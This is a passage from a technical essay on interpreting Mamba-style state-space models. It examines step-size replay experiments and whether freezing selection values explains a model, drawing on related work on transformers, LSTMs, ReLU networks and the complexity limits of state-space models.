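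The noise exists because a short code can't keep a thousand tokens perfectly apart. It gets worse with more stored facts and better with a larger state or embedding. For a single query, with N state entries, D embedding dimensions, N_f facts and a vocabulary of V tokens, the predicted chance of correct recall is about

Φ( √(ND / (N_f + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 16 facts, a vocabulary of 1,024 and an embedding of 64 dimensions, the formula gives 44% for a state of 4 numbers, 81% for 8 and 97% for 16.

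Trained linear models followed this curve closely. Full Mamba models, which have step sizes, decays and gates, followed a curve of the same shape once Koren and colleagues roughly halved the weight of N_f in the formula. They also translated a trained linear model's state back into vocabulary terms and recovered a readable table of the stored pairs. A recurrence recalled almost perfectly with a two-token convolution and failed completely without it.

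This is good evidence that B and C can route information by content. It also shows that this kind of recall doesn't need variable step sizes or decays, although full models may use them to recall more facts with the same state. Variable step sizes have little use in this task because the query comes last and no pair is marked as more worth storing than another.

### Replaying step sizes on another prompt

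Step sizes matter much more when the question comes before the text. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz built such a task for *Beyond State Capacity*. The prompt names a person, lists a phonebook and ends with a request for that person's number. A model with a small memory should do this well, since it can skip every entry but one.

The researchers tested two Mamba-2 models, an 8-billion-parameter one from Nvidia and a 7.3-billion-parameter one for code, Codestral Mamba. Both did worse as the phonebook got longer. But when the word "target" was put in front of the right entry, the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phonebooks more than doubled. The state evidently had room for the phone number, but the model had failed to store it well without the extra word.

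The two versions of each prompt made it possible to replay the step sizes from one prompt on another:

1. Run the model on both versions and save the step sizes at the ten digits of the right number, for every head in every layer.
2. Run the unmarked version again, but insert the step sizes from the marked version at those ten tokens.
3. Do the same in the other direction.

The experiment used 500 phonebooks for each model, with 150 entries each for the Nvidia model and 400 for Codestral. Using the marked version's step sizes on the unmarked version raised accuracy almost to the marked version's level. Using the unmarked version's step sizes on the marked version lowered accuracy to the unmarked version's level. In both cases, the model computed its write and read vectors as usual.

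Yarden and colleagues also replaced the entire input to each layer at the ten digits, which changes the write vectors, read vectors and value stream as well as the step sizes. As they extended the replacement to more layers, accuracy rose much as it had when they replaced only the step sizes. So the word "target" appears to help mainly by changing the step sizes of the digits that follow it.

The experiment by Yarden and colleagues is the strongest evidence for selection by step size. It is compatible with the small effects found in Mamba-2 by Jiang and Zhang, who changed only the heads that react to the beginning-of-text marker and measured the loss near boundaries. Yarden and colleagues changed every head in every layer, at exactly the tokens that contained the answer, in a task that requires the model to keep a few tokens and ignore thousands.

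Multiplying the ten step sizes by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100%, even though a larger step size at each digit also erases more of the digits before it. In a head with A = −1 and the same step size Δ at all ten digits, the first digit's strength in the state after the tenth is Δ · exp(−9Δ), which is largest when Δ is 1/9. Raising Δ from 0.005 to 0.05 makes the first digit almost seven times as strong, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces its strength to about a sixth. The success of the boost therefore suggests that the heads that store the number either had very small step sizes at these tokens or decay slowly.

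Step sizes have a lot of control, yet the model sets them badly. A token's step size can reflect its relevance only if the vector that enters the layer at that token already does. Yarden and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to tell the right entry from the others using the token's vector. When the word "target" was present, a classifier could do this after one or two layers, but without it the classifiers kept improving for nearly ten layers. The step sizes reflected the difference only several layers after that.

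The step sizes often reflected a token's relevance too late. Replaying step sizes helped mainly in the early and middle layers, including some where the token's vector already marked it as relevant but the original step sizes did not yet do so. The classifiers show only what information is present, not whether the model uses it, so the causal evidence comes from the replay experiment.

The replay covered only the step sizes, and the decays that follow from them, at ten tokens. The two prompts differed by one word and contained the same phone number. Nobody appears to have published the full experiment, which would record the step sizes, write vectors and read vectors at every token of one text and reuse them all on another.

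A researcher could record all the selection values on one of the prompts about Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then replay them on a second prompt with the same sentence structure but three new names. If the model still gave the right new name, the recorded values would depend mainly on sentence structure, and the value stream would carry the names. If it failed, the selection values would contain information about the particular names.

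## Does fixing the selection values explain the model?

If selection values recorded on one text worked on no other, a critic could say that the frozen model had never explained anything. The objection doesn't rest on any detail of Mamba. For any function f, however complicated, and any nonzero input x, the matrix

M = f(x) xᵀ / (xᵀx)

turns x into f(x) exactly. It contains nothing but the recorded input and output. In the three-token example, M is the row of three equal weights that also gave the right answer. Exact replay on one input therefore can't show that a frozen layer explains the live one.

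Networks with ReLU units raise the same problem. Fixing which units are active makes such a network affine (a linear map plus a constant), but few people would accept the resulting matrix as an account of how the network recognises a dog. That matrix does at least predict how the output responds to a small change in the image, because such a change usually leaves the same units active. The linear map obtained by fixing Mamba's selection values generally does not, because almost any change in the input also changes those values.

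Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this to whole transformers. In many of these models, every operation can be written as A(x) · x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden froze the attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP gates, and obtained one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's output vector. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10^−13 for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Golden calls the result "pointwise" linear because every text requires new matrices.

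Golden argues that the matrices are informative because they have very low rank and their main directions translate into readable tokens. For example, Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". The output directions of its matrices translate into "most" and "first", and the input directions into "bridge", "Marin" and "is". However, the trivial matrix f(x)xᵀ/(xᵀx) would meet much the same criteria, because it has rank one, its output direction is the predicted vector, and its input direction is the input.

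In a pilot experiment with Qwen 3 8B, Golden took an intermediate layer's frozen matrices for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's normal output. The model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden presents this as a way to steer a model, but it also supports the critic. The new prompt doesn't mention the bridge, so the bridge must have come from the matrices, which the analysis treats as constants.

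The usual reply is that M(x)x is worth writing down when M is easier to understand than the whole function, because M is simple to compute, changes little across inputs, or consists of a few parts that the model reuses. Mamba partly meets the last condition. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one block of the 370-million-parameter model has about a billion hidden attention weights, all computed from about two million step sizes, 32,000 entries of B and C, and the learned matrix A. But the value stream also has about two million entries, so the selection values are numerous enough to encode the answer.

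### How much of a change the frozen map predicts

The dispute becomes measurable when the input changes. If x changes by Δx and the matrix by ΔM, the output changes by

Δy = MΔx + (ΔM)x + ΔMΔx

The first term is the frozen model's prediction, the second is the effect of the new selection values on the old signal, and the third is the joint effect of both changes. In the three-token example, doubling the second input changes the row of weights from (0.5, 2, 2) ln 2 to (0.25, 4, 2) ln 2. The three terms are 2 ln 2, 1.75 ln 2 and 2 ln 2, so the frozen map accounts for 35% of the change. The trivial matrix, whose equal weights contain no information about the layer, would account for 26%, so by this measure the frozen map is only slightly better.

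Even within this one layer, the percentage depends on how the input changes. The frozen map accounts for 55% of the effect of a very small increase in the second input, where the joint term vanishes, and for 133% of the drop after a deletion. The percentage also depends on which run supplies the selection values. If they were recorded on the doubled input, the frozen map would account for 70% of the effect of doubling, because its share would then include the joint term. An analyst should therefore report all three terms and the result for the trivial matrix.

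Four runs are enough to measure the terms in a real model. The analyst takes two texts with the same number of tokens and runs each with its own recorded selection values and with the other text's. Running the second text with the first text's values and subtracting the first text's normal output gives MΔx. Running the first text with the second text's values and subtracting the same output gives (ΔM)x. The joint term is the rest of the difference between the two normal outputs. In the phonebook experiment, replaying the marked prompt's step sizes was enough to produce almost all of the gain in accuracy, so (ΔM)x evidently dominated there.

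The result also depends on where the frozen map begins. If it covers the whole model, x is the list of token embeddings, and M contains everything the model computed about the context through its selection values. If it covers one layer, x is a value stream that all earlier layers have contributed to, and MΔx can be a larger part of the change.

Ameisen and colleagues made a related measurement on a transformer. They changed a feature's activation in both their frozen replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, which they suspect is due to the normalization denominators. Their MLP substitutes also contribute to the error, so these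 figures don't isolate the error caused by freezing.

An expansion can be exact under more than one choice of which quantities to freeze. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi et al., 2023) studies recurrent networks whose gates multiply two linear functions of the input. Swapping the two functions leaves the network unchanged, so the weights don't determine which is the gate and which is the signal. Mamba-1 has a similar ambiguity. Each entry of its state receives the product of an entry of B and a value from one channel, and the layer computes both from the same stream. An analyst could freeze the channel values and let B vary instead. The expansion would still be linear and exact, but it would trace the prediction back through W_B to different features in the layers below.

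### A network with 27 matrices

The best example of an informative M comes from a network built for the purpose. In the design of Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, each character x has its own matrix W_x and vector b_x, and the state follows

h_t = W_(x_t) h_(t−1) + b_(x_t)

The recurrence contains no other nonlinearity. For text made of 26 letters and the space, the network uses the same 27 matrices at every position of every text.

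Unrolling the recurrence gives each character's contribution to the next prediction, as it does for a frozen Mamba layer. After "annual reve", for example, the contributions from "reve" alone favour "r", as in "reverse". Adding the contributions from "annual" shifts the prediction to "n", as in "revenue". A character's contribution depends only on that character and the ones after it, so "reve" would contribute the same after any other word. The analyst can therefore make correct predictions about texts without running the model on them.

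This network performed as well as an LSTM on Wikipedia text when both had about 1.3 million parameters, at 1.58 and 1.59 bits per character (lower is better). A version with the same matrix for every character reached only 3.1. Much of the network's performance clearly comes from its input-dependent matrices, and the network is still interpretable. But it did worse than the LSTM at smaller sizes, and on a larger benchmark its best result was 1.36 bits per character, compared with 1.1 for the LSTM.

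Foerster and colleagues fully analysed a version with 35 units that tracks the nesting depth of two kinds of brackets. In a suitable basis, the state marks the current depth of each kind with a single 1. The matrix for "[" moves the square-bracket mark up one step, to a maximum depth of five, and leaves the other mark alone. Recording the matrices on one string and treating them as constants would hide the counting, because all of it happens in the matrices. The full analysis succeeds because every possible string uses only five matrices, one for each of the four brackets and one for a filler character.

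Mamba-2's first layer is closest to this design because its step sizes depend on a single token and fit into a table. In higher layers, the step sizes can depend on all the preceding text, so a table cannot cover them.

### Gates and signals trained apart

*Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (Levy, Lee and colleagues, 2018) also tests how much of a network's ability lies in its gates. An LSTM's memory cell holds a sum of earlier content weighted by the gates. The researchers removed parts of the LSTM and retrained it.

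| Version | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 38.19 |
| Content depends only on the current token | 80.5 | 37.84 |
| Content and gates depend only on the current token | 83.3 | 36.98 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 26.52 |

Lower perplexity and higher BLEU, a measure of translation quality, indicate better performance. In the second version, a word contributes the same content whatever came before it, and only the gates respond to context. Performance barely drops. This helps anyone tracing the content, but it also means that all the modelling of context happens in the weights, which a frozen analysis takes as given.

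The third version supports the defender. Its gates depend only on the current token, as Mamba's selection values nearly do within a layer, yet it performs nearly as well as the full LSTM. However, the translation model stacks several layers, so the gates in its upper layers still receive context from below. The last row overstates the importance of the gates, because removing them also removes the memory cell and leaves a simple recurrent network.

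In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020), the separation is cleaner. The paper treats each ReLU unit as a gate that is open or closed, and writes the network's output as a sum over paths:

output = Σ_p (input at the start of p) × (1 if every gate on p is open, otherwise 0) × (product of the weights on p)

To separate gates from weights, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used two networks of the same shape. The first network only computes which gates are open for each image. The second uses those gates instead of its own, and training changes only its weights, which start at random. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

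| Task and network | Gates from an untrained network | Gates from a trained network | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling | 67.09 | 79.68 | 80.32 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional without pooling | 64.86 | 71.40 | 72.43 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.14 |

With gates from a trained network, the new weights recover almost all of the accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all useful information is in the gates. This is probably the best experimental support for the critic. The gates in this experiment still respond to each image, and only the weights that compute them are fixed. Most of what the network learned in training is how the gates should depend on the image, and recording the gates on a single image discards that dependence.

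The conclusion is somewhat too strong. The model reaches 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random gates, compared with 10% for guessing, so trained weights can classify most of the images correctly without learned gates.

The same paper offers a way to measure how stable a path expansion is, by counting the open paths that two inputs share. If two images share 90% of their open gates in each of four hidden layers, they share about 66% of their open paths. With 48 such layers, they would share only 0.6%. Mamba's selection values vary continuously and its paths can bypass layers, so the loss should be less severe, but small differences can still accumulate over many layers.

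Training can also produce very simple solutions. Zucchet and colleagues trained a gated recurrent network with 100 hidden neurons to imitate an attention layer without softmax, and could then remove 86 of the neurons. Of the remaining 14, ten accumulated products of keys and values without decay, and four kept only the current query. Comparing the two layers' formulas confirmed that they computed nearly the same function, including on inputs unlike the training data. But the decays in this network were the same for every input, so the experiment provides little evidence about Mamba's.

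### Why a head attended where it did

Researchers who study transformers took the objection seriously, because with the attention patterns frozen they couldn't explain some of their most interesting cases. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The frozen analysis traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active just after the letter B in the question, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

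Kamath and colleagues then split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. In the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features at option B raised the scores of the heads that carried the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features at B and added them at A or C, which changed the model's answer. They couldn't fully explain how the "correct answer" features arose, because their features did not capture part of the earlier computation.

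Another case shows how completely an answer can depend on the attention pattern. The model said yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Similar features at the word "banana" fed into the features behind both answers, but different heads carried the information. One group attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it didn't. Steering the attention scores from "yellow" to "red" was enough to turn the "yes" into a "no". With frozen patterns, an analyst would see which heads carried the information, but not that the colour comparison had selected them.

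The method explains the scores before the softmax, so it doesn't directly show why a head preferred one token to the others. The number of paths through several heads is also exponential, so Kamath and colleagues computed attributions only between neighbouring layers. But with their choice of features, this made the steps through MLP layers nonlinear again.

### The same method for C · B and the step sizes

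For Mamba, part of this method should work better than for transformers. Suppose the value streams at tokens i and j are sums of features, x_i = Σ_a u_a and x_j = Σ_b v_b. Then

C_i · B_j = Σ_(a,b) u_aᵀ (W_Cᵀ W_B) v_b

and every pair of features has an exact share of the score. Without a softmax, other tokens can't compete for the weight through their scores. In Mamba-2, a pair that supplies 30% of the score therefore also supplies 30% of the weight, given the step sizes and decays. In Mamba-1, the analyst has to include the separate decays of the 16 state entries in the product, but the sum over pairs remains exact.

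With 100 active features per token, each pair of tokens has 10,000 pairs of features. A transformer needs a separate list of these pairs for each head, but all heads in a Mamba-2 block share B and C, so they can use the same list. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found low-rank, readable components in the query–key interactions of transformers, which suggests that analysts may not need to examine every pair. It is not yet known whether C · B is equally readable.

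The features should ideally come from the residual stream, which all layers write to. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, the short convolution and its SiLU complicate this. If the analyst records the SiLU factors, the sum stays exact, but each side covers four tokens, which gives 16 blocks of feature pairs instead of one. Mamba-3 avoids this problem, but the analyst must record the denominators of its normalized read and write vectors, and the rotation between two tokens depends on the text between them.

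Step sizes need a different treatment because they pass through a softplus and then an exponential. The accumulated decay between two tokens is the exponential of A times the summed step sizes, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. If A = −1 and three tokens have step sizes of 0.1, 2 and 0.1, about 11% of the earlier content remains, and the middle token accounts for 91% of the logarithm. This division among tokens is exact, whereas a softmax denominator doesn't split into separate shares, because its logarithm applies to the whole sum of exponentials.

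Dividing a single step size among features is harder. Each feature adds its own amount to z, the input to the softplus. Suppose z is −5 without two of the features, and each of them adds 3. Either feature alone raises the step size by 0.12, but together they raise it by 1.31, more than ten times as much. Features in effect multiply the step size when z is far below zero and add to it when z is far above zero.

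For A = −1, one change of scale removes the problem. The decay is then 1/(1 + e^z), so

log(decay / (1 − decay)) = −z

and every feature has an exact share of the decay's log-odds, as in logistic regression. For other values of A, the decay is (1 + e^z)^A, which still depends on the features only through z. An analyst who understands z therefore understands the step size too. But there is no equally natural way to divide the final weight, which is a product of the score, one step size and many decays, among all the features that affect it.

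A critic can still object that the features in z came from earlier layers, whose selection values also need explaining. The defender can answer that this regress ends at the embeddings, and that each step involves either pairs of features or a single number z per token and head. Even so, explaining one step size near the top of a 48-layer model may take dozens of such steps.

### What a gate learns to filter

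Theory gives some support to the idea that selection values can follow a simple rule. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how gradient descent trains a simplified Mamba with one layer and one head, followed by a small MLP. In this model, one gate, g_t = σ(wᵀx_t), sets both writing and forgetting, where w is a single vector. Training starts at w = 0, so every gate is 1/2 at first.

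In the data Shandirasegaran and colleagues use, each token is a noisy copy of one of several patterns. Two patterns matter for the label, and the rest are filler. In one task, the label depends on which of the two is more frequent. They prove that in this task w turns towards the relevant patterns, so the layer writes those tokens more strongly. The number of examples needed grows as the inverse square of the difference between the two patterns' shares, so halving the difference requires about four times as many examples.

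In the other task, both patterns occur twice, and the label depends on which pair is closer together. Favouring one pattern doesn't help, because both are equally frequent. Training instead reduces the response to filler and leaves the response to the relevant patterns nearly unchanged. If the misleading pair is far apart, the number of training steps roughly doubles with each additional position between the relevant pair, probably because the gates start at 1/2 and so halve the memory at every token.

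In both cases, the vector w explains the gates on every text, which is what the defender needs. An analyst could freeze the gates to see which tokens reached the output, then look at w to see why. However, the proofs assume that a token's relevance can be read from its own vector. In the phonebook task, relevance depends on a name that appeared earlier, and pretrained Mamba-2 models needed several layers before their step sizes reflected that relevance.

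### Computation that must pass through the transition matrices

In some tasks, the whole computation lies in how the selection values depend on the input, and holding those values fixed hides it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give an example in which five people each hold a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and then Alice and Carl trade. After a long series of trades, the model must output who holds which coin. A one-layer recurrence can solve this if its state lists the coins and each trade multiplies the state by a matrix that swaps two entries.

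Freezing this layer gives a map that is correct for some input changes and wrong for others. If Bob had the odd coin at the start instead of Carl, the frozen map would still track it correctly through all the trades. In the three-way split, ΔM would be zero, so the frozen map would account for the entire change. If one of the trades were different, Δx would be zero and the frozen map would miss the entire change. "Stable across inputs" is therefore too vague a condition, because the matrix stays the same when the coin's first holder changes but not when a trade does.

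Mamba can't carry out this solution, because its decays can only shrink each entry separately, not swap two entries. More generally, Merrill and colleagues prove that state-space models stay within a complexity class called TC0 if their transition matrices are diagonal or don't depend on the input. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. Transformers are also limited to TC0. Tracking arbitrary trades among five people lies outside TC0, unless a widely held conjecture is false. In their experiments, S4, Mamba and transformers failed to learn this kind of task with a fixed number of layers. A simple recurrent network and a state-space model with non-diagonal, input-dependent transition matrices each learned it with one layer.

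The proof covers the entire model, including the layers that compute the selection values, so it limits how much computation we can miss by holding those values fixed. On long texts, a Mamba can't use the selection values to carry out arbitrary sequences of swaps. But TC0 still includes many computations, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, and the limit has little bearing on short texts.

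The proof doesn't cover Gated DeltaNet, because its transition matrix depends on the input and isn't diagonal. Apart from the decay, this matrix is I − βkkᵀ. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, it would swap two entries exactly, and the trade would become a constant in the frozen form. In the version that Yang and colleagues describe, β is between 0 and 1, which is too small for this swap. At β = 1, the layer replaces both entries with their average, which erases who held which coin.
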